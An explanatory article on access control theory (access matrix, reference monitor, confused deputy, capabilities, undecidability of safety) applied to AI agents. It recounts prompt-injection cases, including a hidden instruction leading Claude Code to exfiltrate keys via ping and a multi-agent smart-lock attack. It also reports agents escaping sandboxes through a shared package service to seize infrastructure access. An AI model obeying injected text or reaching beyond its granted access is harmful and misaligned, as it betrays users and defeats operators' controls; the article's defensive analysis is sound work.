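# Formal access control theory and the limits it can set on AI agents

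## Subjects, rights and policies: the basic concepts

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. It developed in the 1960s, when several people began to share one computer and its operators had to keep each person's programs and files separate. From the early 1970s, computer scientists turned the practice into a theory by describing permissions as mathematical objects and working out what can happen when people and programs pass them on or combine them. The theory now also applies to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses at run time which outside programs and services to call to carry out a task. An agent that can read a company's files and send its mail can do harm with either ability, and because the model chooses the steps as it goes, nobody can list them beforehand. How tightly access control models designed for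 shared mainframes can limit such an agent is now a practical question.

A *subject* is an active party, either a person or a running program. An *object* is a thing that a subject acts on, such as a file. A *right* is a named kind of access, such as read or print. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the example of an airline. A reservations clerk is allowed to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A gate clerk is also allowed to print the list of everyone booked on the flight. The airline may want to withhold that list from reservations clerks so that a police request for it goes to a manager at the right level. In this example, the clerks are subjects, the passenger list is an object and printing is a right.

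A *policy* is the set of rules that determines which subjects may exercise which rights over which objects, and under what conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder define a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, which makes it the unit of accountability. For AI agents, the term needs a slightly broader meaning that covers any person, organisation or agent in whose name somebody acts, or whose text influences the action.

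Saltzer and Schroeder also pointed out why access control needs theory. A secure system must meet the negative requirement of preventing *all* unauthorised use. People can show that a feature works by using it, but to show that no path leads to a forbidden access, they have to account for every path.

### The access matrix

The standard model is the *access matrix*, which Lampson (1971) proposed in *Protection*. It is a table with a row for each subject (Lampson's word was "domain"), a column for each object, and in each cell the rights that the subject holds over the object. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, put the same idea in a form that supports proofs. They describe a system at any moment by its current subjects (a set *S*), its current objects (a set *O*) and the matrix *P*. Each cell *P*[*s*, *o*] is a subset of *R*, a finite set of rights. Every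 subject also counts as an object, so *S* ⊆ *O* and each subject has a column as well as a row. This lets the matrix record rights of one subject over another, such as the right to stop a program or to hand it work.

Their example starts with two processes, Sam and Joe, and a matrix of empty cells. Four commands then fill one cell each. With the first two, Sam creates the files Code and Data, which adds the right *own* to Sam's row for each file. With the other two, Sam gives Joe the right to execute Code and the right to read Data.

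In a real system most cells are empty, so engineers rarely store the whole table and instead store it by column or by row. An *access control list* is a column attached to an object. The list for Data records that Sam owns the file and Joe may read it. A *capability list* is a row attached to a subject, so Joe's list records that he may execute Code and read Data. Each entry in it is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. Systems built on capabilities differ from those built on access control lists in more than storage. Columns make it easy to find out who can reach a given file, and rows show what a given subject can reach. For an agent the row is usually more interesting, because it lists what the agent could do directly in the worst case.

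### The reference monitor and two principles

An access matrix has no effect unless some component checks each attempted access against it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the requirements for that component. The study, written for the US Air Force, dealt with machines that held both secret and unclassified data for users with different clearances. Anderson's panel was worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts who wrote programs to get at data they were not authorized to see. Operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions, and most of that code had unrestricted access to memory, so a flaw almost anywhere in it could give such a user control of the whole machine.

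Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against what the policy allows the subject to do, including the kind of access, such as reading or writing. It has three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because nobody could certify a system whose checker an attacker can alter. The system must always invoke it, even for the operating system's own programs. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are satisfied that it is correct, which no one could do with the operating systems of 1972. Anderson added a caution that still matters: a reference monitor does not define what security means for a given system, so that definition has to come from the policy.

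Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for such mechanisms, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Two of them matter most for agents. The principle of *complete mediation* is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should distrust any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. The principle of *least privilege* is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse.

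Complete mediation requires the monitor to check every access, while least privilege limits the rights that the matrix grants. If the matrix grants a subject more rights than it needs, even a flawless monitor will let the subject use them.

### What an AI agent adds

The developer of a conventional program fixes its steps in advance. On Android, for instance, an app's developer picks the permissions the app needs from a set list, and the user approves them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, explains why this approach does not work for agents. A user gives an agent a goal in ordinary language, the goal may change during the conversation, and the model selects the operations. Each operation is a *tool call*, a request, with a name and arguments, to an outside program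 or service.

Least privilege becomes harder to apply as a result. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, and that two routes to the same goal can need different rights. For example, an agent can analyse records on the user's own machine or upload them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another company. The "privileges necessary to complete the job" therefore cannot be determined until somebody has decided how to do the job.

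The other novelty is that the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request, and the web pages, emails and files it fetches as a single stream of text. Developers put markers between the parts, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a lack of privilege isolation between inputs of different trust levels. Older systems do have such a barrier. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or as executable but not both, and a database can accept a query in a form that prevents it from treating a user's input as a command. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next piece of text from the text so far.

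In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model departs from its task. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the model's input, and indirect when they are in content the model reads later. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the screening software to approve the candidate. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) formulates the attack more cleanly, with *t* as the legitimate request together with the system's own instructions, and *u* as the untrusted content needed to fulfil the request. The attacker adds an instruction δ to *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. Text in *u* may properly inform and even guide the work, but it cannot by itself authorise a departure from *t*.

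*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an injection attack that got past the permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before it ran many of the shell commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before it ran ping, a harmless-looking command that tests whether another machine responds. Following a malicious prompt hidden in a code file, the agent read secret keys from a configuration file and then pinged an address that contained them. The address lookup sent the keys to the attacker's server.

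*SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep data between requests, points out that an attacker can succeed without giving the agent any instruction, by supplying a false value such as a bank account number. The agent then follows exactly the sequence of actions the user intended but sends the money to the wrong account.

Models have become much harder to fool. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. An outer limit will therefore matter less often, but it is still needed. A patient attacker can try more than 15 times, and these rates were measured on known attacks,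 whereas a rule outside the model blocks the action whatever the model decides.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends that designers treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and put the reference monitor between the model and its tools. The monitor then refuses a forbidden call whether it results from an injection, an honest mistake or a harmful goal of the model's own. The paper also warns against using a second language model as the monitor. Such a model would fail Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can analyse it thoroughly enough to be sure that it is correct.

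Complete mediation is still easy to get wrong. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards disabled, agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network connections. They could still use a shared service that supplied software packages and could make outbound requests on their behalf. The agents used this service to get past the restrictions, compromise infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The operators had restricted the agents' direct connections but had not adequately checked requests made through the shared service, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle requires.

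Agents mostly use tokens and scopes to reach outside services. A *token* is a credential that a program presents to a service with a request. A *scope* is the named class of operations that a token permits, such as "send mail" in a service that uses OAuth, a common standard for giving another program limited access.

### An example: Dana's report

This example, adapted from one in Zhou and Zhang, shows where the difficulties lie. Dana, who works for a company, asks an AI agent, the assistant, to write a report from a set of approved records and mail it to one recipient at a partner firm. The assistant may use a second agent, the helper, to review the draft. Dana gives the assistant a *task grant*, which is part of Dana's authority, limited to this task and subject to its conditions. The conditions are that the report draws only on the approved records, and that only the finished report goes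 out, and only to that recipient.

There are three subjects (Dana, the assistant and the helper), three further objects (the records, the draft and the mail service) and four rights (read, write, send and delegate). *Delegate* in a cell means that the subject in that row may pass rights it holds to the subject in that column. Once the assistant has shared the draft for review, the matrix looks like this:

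| | Dana | Assistant | Helper | Records | Draft | Mail service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dana** | | delegate | | read | read, write | send |
| **Assistant** | | | delegate | read | read, write | send |
| **Helper** | | | | | read | |

The draft's access control list is its column in the table, which lets Dana and the assistant read and write the draft and lets the helper read it. The assistant's capability list is its row, from the delegate right over the helper to the send right on the mail service. Each entry has an obvious purpose, and a reference monitor could enforce the table exactly, but three questions would remain.

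One is how rights can spread. The helper has no access to the records, but the assistant can read them and can delegate to the helper, so a single step could fill the empty cell. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the general difficulty by asking whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could access file X. To answer that, one must check O'Hara's present rights, then whether O'Hara can change who has access to the file, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. Lampson's matrix partly addressed this with a flag on each right that determines whether its holder may copy it to others. But a flag governs only one step, and Dana needs to know whether *any* sequence of steps can give a particular right to a subject that should not have it. Theorists call this the safety question.

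The table also does not control what permitted actions can do in combination. The assistant may read the records and send mail. If it reads a confidential record and mails the text to a stranger, it has used only rights listed in its row, and a monitor that checks each access separately against the table will allow both. An instruction hidden in one of the records could cause this leak without any additional rights. Saltzer and Schroeder described the missing control as putting strings on information. For example, a tax adviser may see a client's income but should not be able to pass it on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. In 1975 they found that few systems had such controls and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

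The cells of the matrix are coarser than the task. Dana approved only some records, but the matrix has a single column for all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder compared such an object to a vault of diamonds, where anyone with the combination can take any of the stones. The cell for the mail service is coarser still, since *send* covers every recipient and every text. Even if Dana writes the right conditions into a policy, they may not reach the mail service. Zhou and Zhang observe that if the service receives only a token with the scope "send mail", it can validate the token correctly and still deliver the report to the wrong person.

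## Permission, authority and the confused deputy

In the matrix for Dana's report, the helper may read the draft and nothing else. Suppose the assistant asks the helper to check a figure and pastes the relevant passage from the records into the message. Every step was permitted, and the helper now has the passage even though its cell for the records is still empty. The matrix lists *permissions*, which are direct rights to perform one operation on one object. A subject's *authority* is wider and covers all the effects the subject can bring about, directly or through others. Here, the helper's authority includes learning what the records contain.

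*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on how separately written programs can cooperate without damaging each other's work, defined permission and authority informally. The distinction has an older form in the take-grant model, which draws subjects and objects as points and rights as arrows between them. *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) observes that when somebody shows a user a document the user has no right to read, the user gains information but no new right. The model's *de jure* rules describe only how rights pass between subjects, so a separate set of *de facto* rules adds dashed arrows for possible flows of information. Under the *pass* rule, if *y* can read *z* and can write to *x*, a dashed "read" arrow goes from *x* to *z*. If the assistant is *y*, the records are *z*, the helper is *x*, and a message counts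 as a write, the helper gets a dashed arrow to the records. Because this arrow isn't a right, the helper cannot pass it on as one. Bishop also cautiously assumes that information has flowed wherever it could.

A reference monitor looks up permissions, but the harm Dana fears depends on authority, which depends partly on what other subjects do with their own rights. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of Miller's two terms, using a simplified object-oriented language. It distinguishes current bounds from eventual ones, and topological bounds, which depend on how the programs are connected, from behavioural bounds, which also depend on what the programs do. A behavioural bound can be tighter, but it requires someone to predict the programs' behaviour. This is rarely possible for a language model, so Dana should assume that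 the helper can learn whatever the assistant can read.

### Hardy's compiler

Most indirect authority is intended. For example, a user who has no right to control a printer directly can still print through a program that has that right. This becomes a problem when the user can make the program use its rights for a purpose other than the one they were granted for.

The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its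 own directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL.

A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No access check failed, and even a reference monitor that met all of Anderson's requirements would have allowed the request, because the compiler had the right to write to BILL. The user supplied the file's name, but the right to write to it came from the compiler's licence. If the operating system had checked only the user's rights, it would have refused the request. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to express which one it meant to use for a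 given file. A *confused deputy* is a program that one party leads to misuse authority it holds from another.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse output files in other directories, because users have good reasons to name them. It also cannot refuse every name in SYSX, since some users may have legitimate access there. A check for BILL would protect only one sensitive file, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever another appeared. The output code had been correct until the engineers granted the licence. They would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice that the licence broke it.

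They tried a more general fix, a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file on the user's authority, so a request for BILL would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and rights over things other than files worked through different mechanisms.

### Names that carry their own rights

Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user who runs it supplies another for the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler writes each kind of output through the matching capability and never handles a file name. A user who has no capability for BILL therefore can't send the debugging output there by typing its name.

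Capabilities are the rows of the access matrix and access control lists are its columns, but *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the idea that the two are therefore equivalent, which it calls the Equivalence Myth. It argues that the matrix is a snapshot and doesn't specify how its cells may change. The matrix also doesn't show how programs refer to things. An access control list is kept with the file and points to subjects, so a program needs a separate way to name the file, such as a string that anybody can type. A capability points from the program to the file, so it can also serve as the file's name.

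Access control lists also have to name their subjects, which gives administrators a reason to keep subjects few and stable. The subjects are usually user accounts. Capability systems treat each running instance of a program as a subject with its own rights. An assistant that runs under Dana's account can do whatever Dana can do, whereas a capability system could start a new instance for this one report and give it only the rights the report needs.

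Another objection is that capabilities spread without control. Miller and colleagues trace it to an argument that Boebert published in 1984. In Boebert's example, subjects may read files at or below their own secrecy level and write to files at or above it. Alice, at the low level, has a capability for writing to a low file and stores it in that file. Bob, at the high level, may read the file, so he obtains the capability and can copy secrets into the low file. Miller and colleagues accept the argument for systems in which a capability is a string of bits that programs can copy like any other data. In most capability systems, though, the operating system or language runtime keeps capabilities apart from data and controls their transfer separately, so Bob can read the low file's data without receiving any capability from it. Most of these systems also let Alice pass a capability to Bob only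 if she already holds one for reaching Bob, so two unconnected groups of programs can never become connected by passing capabilities.

Miller and colleagues argue that a capability can be taken back, contrary to a complaint about capability systems. Alice can give Bob access to a forwarder, a small object that relays his messages, and later switch the forwarder off.

They attribute what went wrong at Tymshare to *ambient authority*, which a program exercises without selecting it. (They use "authority" for the ability to access a resource, which is closer to a permission.) They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. When a program tries to open a file, whether it succeeds depends on who is running the program. In a capability system, the program has to present a specific capability for that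 file.

Miller and colleagues claim only that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse, not that it guarantees one. A deputy that tries every capability it holds until one works, like someone trying every key on a ring, is as exposed as a deputy that can't choose which authority to use. It has to remember the purpose for which it received each capability.

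### An agent with many capabilities

Suppose Dana's assistant has no general right to send mail, only a capability for one mailbox, the recipient's at the partner firm. An instruction hidden in a record can contain a stranger's address, but the address is only text and doesn't give the assistant a capability to send mail there. The assistant therefore cannot mail the stranger, even if the instruction fools the model. It could still send the intended recipient the wrong record.

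A useful assistant will hold more than one such capability. It might also be able to post notices on the company's public website. In Hardy's compiler, a programmer decides once, in code, which capability goes with which output, whereas in an agent the model decides at each step, based on all the text in front of it, including the records. A label such as "only for public notices" would be one more sentence for the model to weigh against the others. An attacker's text cannot create a capability that the assistant lacks, but it can influence which one the assistant uses and what it sends, even if the assistant can tell its capabilities apart.

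Some tasks also require the agent to take the object's name from untrusted text. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a homeowner asked an agent to grant door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. The agent ran under CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before any untrusted text comes in. The sequence stayed as planned, but text that the researchers added to the message replaced the ID, and the agent gave the wrong person access. As in Hardy's case, the name and the right came from different sources, here the message and the homeowner. Joining them would have helped only if the daughter's ID had reached the agent through a channel that strangers could not write to, but the homeowner had asked the agent to get it from the message.

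Capabilities therefore reduce what a confused agent can do, especially when each instance holds few of them. To reduce it further, a monitor has to check what led to a request as well as which right the request uses.

### SEAgent

Ji and colleagues built such a monitor, SEAgent, starting from a broad definition of *privilege escalation*. For a user's query *q*, let *T<sub>q</sub>* be the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it, where an action is a tool call or a message to another agent, together with its arguments. An agent escalates its privileges if it ever produces an action τ ∉ *T<sub>q</sub>*. The term usually means obtaining rights or effects beyond those granted, but this definition compares the agent's actions with what the task needs. An assistant with a general *send* right therefore escalates if it emails a stranger when the task doesn't require it, even though the matrix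 allows the email.

This definition comes close to what a user cares about, but no monitor can apply it directly. Ji and colleagues say that *T<sub>q</sub>* is defined by an oracle and is often unknown in advance. There may also be more than one minimal set, since two routes to the same goal can need different rights, as Zhou and Zhang pointed out. The definition also counts a harmless extra web search as an escalation. It works better as a standard for judging a run afterwards. SEAgent itself enforces a short list of rules about information flow.

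One of the attacks it should stop is a confused deputy made of several agents. In a home system built on the framework AIOS-AutoGen, the user installs a search agent from an outside source. The search agent cannot open the front door, but a smart-lock agent can, and every agent receives every message. Whenever the user searches for something, the search agent's hidden instructions make it broadcast a request to unlock the door, and the smart-lock agent unlocks it. A search agent without hidden instructions can cause the same result if it reads a web page containing an injected instruction. Ji and colleagues reproduced the attacks on two other multi-agent systems. Broadcasting in effect gives every agent the capability to reach the lock agent. In an object-capability system, the search agent could not send the request unless it had been given that capability, which it does not need for web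 searches.

SEAgent leaves the agents connected and tracks the path of each request. While the agents handle a query, it builds a directed graph whose nodes are the user, the agents, the tools and any databases they use, with an edge for each message, call or result. Developers label the nodes beforehand. A tool's labels record whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trusted or unfiltered, and whether that output is personal. Each rule combines a path through the graph with a condition on the labels, and determines whether SEAgent allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. The rule for confused deputies blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many intermediaries are involved. In the smart-lock case, the path runs from the search agent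 through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call.

SEAgent allows a call if no rule matches it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, refusing anything not expressly permitted. The rules can also be too broad. One blocks email after the agent has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. If Dana's approved records carried those labels, SEAgent would stop the assistant from emailing the finished report to the right person. The rule language permits a more specific rule that checks the recipient, but somebody would have to write it.

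Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool under a separate model. They measured protection on two sets of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and an extended version of InjecAgent. They measured usefulness on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks reworked so that each fitted into a single request.

| | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
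|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through a poisoned database, physical harm | 80.00% | 54.55% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, one-tool tasks | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |

The IsolateGPT figure for the poisoned database applies when IsolateGPT's planning component reads the poisoned text. SEAgent's checks took a few thousandths of a second. Its memory component, which selects what to carry over from earlier requests, was a bigger drawback. With it switched on, average correctness on the original API-Bank tasks was 68.29 percent, compared with 72.97 percent for the unprotected agent. On two-tool tasks, it was 50.00 percent, compared with 74.39 percent.

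The zeros are good evidence that rules about paths stop the attacks they describe, provided the labels are right. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled as unfiltered, before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also allow attacks through its pages that the rule now blocks.

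There is less evidence on confused deputies. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so they demonstrated the defence only on the smart-lock case. They also ran SEAgent on ordinary multi-agent tasks, but without labels or rules, because a language model simulated the tools. It is therefore unknown how many legitimate requests between agents the rules would block.

### Credentials within reach

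An agent can go beyond its task without hostile input prompting it, although Ji and colleagues assume otherwise. The OpenAI agents that broke out through a shared package service had no attacker directing them. That service was a deputy too, because it used its own network access to send requests to destinations the agents chose.

Agents can also gain authority without a deputy, by finding credentials. A token for a mail service is a string of characters, and usually anyone who can read it can use it. Boebert's argument holds for this kind of capability because nothing separates it from ordinary data. If the assistant can read a settings file that contains an administrator's token, its authority includes everything the token gives access to, even though the matrix shows only a right to read that file.

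Better-behaved models will make less use of such finds. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer model is less prone to break out of its sandbox, the enclosed environment in which it runs. This improvement in conduct does not reduce the agent's authority, which depends on what the agent can reach, however rarely it uses that access.

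Operators can reduce an agent's authority by keeping tokens where the agent cannot read them. A separate program outside the sandbox can hold the mail token and attach it to the assistant's requests, much as an operating system keeps capabilities out of ordinary memory. The assistant then has no token to copy or leak. But the program that holds the token becomes a deputy, and if it attaches the token to every request it receives, it will use its authority for requests that should not have it, as the compiler did.

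## Why the spread of rights is undecidable in general

Keeping the mail token outside the sandbox limits what Dana's assistant can do with its current rights. But the access matrix can change, since the assistant may delegate to the helper and a platform might also let it start further agents. Dana therefore still needs to know whether a right can ever reach a subject that should not have it, which is called the safety question. Harrison and colleagues formalized this question in 1976 and proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system.

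### Commands and leaks

Harrison and colleagues call the subjects, objects and matrix at any one moment a *configuration* (*S*, *O*, *P*), and they add a set of rules for changing it. A *protection system* has a finite set *R* of rights and a finite set of *commands*. Each command has a name, parameters that stand for subjects and objects, a list of conditions (which may be empty) and a body. A condition requires a particular right to be present in a particular cell. The body is a sequence of primitive operations, of which there are six:

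- *enter r into (s, o)* adds the right *r* to a cell.
- *delete r from (s, o)* removes it.
- *create subject s* adds an empty row and an empty column.
- *create object o* adds an empty column.
- *destroy subject s* removes the subject's row and column.
- *destroy object o* removes the object's column.

To run a command, someone supplies actual names for its parameters. If all the conditions hold, the system carries out the operations in order, and otherwise nothing changes. Harrison and colleagues kept the commands weak because they wanted to model protection, not general computation. A command has no loops or branches, and it can test whether a right is present but not whether one is absent. Commands can run in any order, each whenever its conditions hold.

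In this notation, the step that worries Dana looks like this:

```
command DELEGATE_read(giver, receiver, object)
    if delegate in (giver, receiver) and
       read in (giver, object)
    then
       enter read into (receiver, object)
end
```

Parameters can stand only for subjects and objects, so the system needs separate commands for passing on *write* and *send*. Both conditions hold in Dana's matrix when the assistant is the giver, the helper is the receiver and the records are the object, so the command fills the helper's empty cell.

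A command *leaks* a right *r* from a configuration *Q* if, for some choice of names, running it on *Q* can enter *r* into a cell that did not contain *r* immediately before. An initial configuration is *unsafe* for *r* if some sequence of commands, possibly empty, leads from it to a configuration from which a command leaks *r*. Otherwise, it is *safe* for *r*. Dana's matrix is therefore unsafe for *read*.

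A leak in this sense need not be bad, since any system that lets people share files will leak rights. If Dana owns a file and can give others access to it, the configuration is unsafe because Dana might do so, but that result is of no use to Dana. Harrison and colleagues therefore remove from the matrix the person who is about to grant the right, along with anyone else who could pass it on but whom that person trusts not to. They then ask whether the remaining subjects can spread the right on their own. In the example, Dana's row and column are removed. The assistant has to stay, because an instruction hidden in a record could make it run any command whose conditions it meets, and it can still give the helper access to the records.

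A right also counts as leaked if the command that enters it then deletes it. One of the 1976 examples is a command for indirect reading, which enters *read* into a cell and then removes it. The matrix is unchanged afterwards, but in a real system the subject could have copied the file in between.

### A Turing machine inside the matrix

The proof of undecidability shows that an access matrix with suitable commands can carry out any computation. It uses the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of cells that is endless to the right, with one symbol in each cell, and a head that is over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes in that cell, which state comes next and whether the head moves left or right. For example, δ(*q*,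 *X*) = (*p*, *Y*, *L*) means that in state *q*, with the head on symbol *X*, the machine writes *Y*, changes to state *p* and moves the head one cell left. The machine starts in state *q*<sub>0</sub> on a blank tape, and one of its states, *q*<sub>f</sub>, is final.

No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. If such an algorithm existed, a program could apply the algorithm to the program's own description and do the opposite of the prediction, halting if the algorithm predicted that it would run forever and running forever otherwise. The algorithm would be wrong about that program.

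Harrison and colleagues turn any Turing machine into a protection system. The system's rights are the machine's states and tape symbols, together with *own* and *end*. Each tape cell that the head has visited becomes a subject, so the first *k* cells are *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>k</sub>. Each subject holds *own* over the next one, which records the order of the cells. If a cell contains *X*, its subject holds the right *X* over itself. The subject under the head also holds the current state as a right over itself, and the last subject holds *end* over itself.

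The *own* links are necessary because commands cannot calculate with names. A command cannot refer to "the cell to the left of *s*<sub>2</sub>", so it instead requires a subject that holds *own* over *s*<sub>2</sub>. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein 2005) gives a version that is easier to draw, in which one subject's row is the tape and the objects are its cells. However, its commands refer to objects *n* − 1 and *n* + 1, which requires arithmetic that the 1976 commands do not have.

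For the leftward move above, the protection system has this command:

```
command MOVE_LEFT_qX(left, current)
    if X in (current, current) and
       q in (current, current) and
       own in (left, current)
    then
       delete X from (current, current)
       enter Y into (current, current)
       delete q from (current, current)
       enter p into (left, left)
end
```

Suppose that the tape so far contains *W*, *X* and *Z*, with the head on the second cell in state *q*. The matrix is then:

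| | *s*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub> | *s*<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***s*<sub>1</sub>** | *W* | *own* | |
| ***s*<sub>2</sub>** | | *X*, *q* | *own* |
| ***s*<sub>3</sub>** | | | *Z*, *end* |

The right *q* appears only in the middle cell, so *current* must be *s*<sub>2</sub>. Only *s*<sub>1</sub> holds *own* over *s*<sub>2</sub>, so *left* must be *s*<sub>1</sub>. After the command has run, the second cell of the tape contains *Y* and the head is on the first cell in state *p*:

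| | *s*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub> | *s*<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***s*<sub>1</sub>** | *W*, *p* | *own* | |
| ***s*<sub>2</sub>** | | *Y* | *own* |
| ***s*<sub>3</sub>** | | | *Z*, *end* |

A move to the right works the same way if the head has already visited the next cell. Otherwise, a different command applies, which requires *end* in the current subject's diagonal cell. This command creates a new subject and gives it the blank symbol, the new state and *end*. It also gives the current subject *own* over the new one and removes its *end*. No other command creates subjects or objects, so the tape could not grow without this one.

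The initial matrix has one subject, which holds *q*<sub>0</sub>, the blank symbol and *end* over itself. Every command deletes one state and enters one, so the matrix always contains exactly one state. Each diagonal cell contains exactly one symbol, and *end* appears only once. At most one command can therefore run at any moment, with only one choice of names, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right *q*<sub>f</sub> leaks exactly when the machine enters its final state. An algorithm that decided safety for every protection system would also decide which Turing machines reach their final states, which no algorithm can do.

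In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li point out and close a small gap in the proof. If the machine's initial state is also its final state, the right *q*<sub>f</sub> is in the matrix from the start, so it never leaks even though the machine has already finished. It is enough to check for this case first.

An exhaustive search can still show that a system is *unsafe*. It tries every sequence of one command, then every sequence of two, and so on, so it will eventually find a leak if one is possible. If no leak is possible, the search may never end, and no other general method can confirm safety in every case.

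Safety can be undecidable even for a single system whose commands are known in advance. Harrison and colleagues show this by translating a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description on its tape, into a protection system. This system has a fixed list of commands, and the program to run is part of the initial matrix. No algorithm can decide which of its initial matrices are safe. The vendor of an agent platform might therefore publish a short, permanent list of commands and let customers fill in only the matrix, and there could still be no checker that gives every customer a correct answer.

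Particular cases can still be settled by proof. Harrison and colleagues compare the situation to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar is ambiguous, but a test can recognise a large class of unambiguous ones, and most programming languages have a grammar in that class. They looked for an equally useful class of protection systems, but the one they found was too restricted to be realistic.

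### One operation per command

That class consists of *mono-operational* systems, in which the body of every command is a single primitive operation. DELEGATE_read meets this requirement, but a command that creates a file and makes somebody its owner does not, because it takes two operations.

Harrison and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide safety for these systems by limiting how long the shortest route to a leak can be. Commands never test whether a right is absent, so deleting something cannot help to meet a condition, and they conclude that deletions and destructions can be left out. A command that creates a subject cannot also enter a right, so every new subject arrives with an empty row and column. Nothing distinguishes one new subject from another, and a single one can stand in for them all. The shortest route therefore has at most one creation, and every other step enters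 a right into a cell that lacked it. With *g* rights, its length is at most

*g*(|*S*| + 1)(|*O*| + 1) + 1,

where |*S*| and |*O*| are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start.

Dana's matrix has four rights, three subjects and six objects, including the subjects. The limit is 4 · 4 · 7 + 1 = 113, so if no leak is possible within 113 commands, none is possible. If the only commands are those for delegating *read*, *write* and *send*, the number of commands that need checking is much smaller. The assistant can give the helper the rights to read the records, write the draft and send mail, after which nobody has anything new to pass on.

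Trying every sequence up to the limit would take exponential time. Harrison and colleagues note that, for any given set of commands, a better algorithm takes only polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the matrix.

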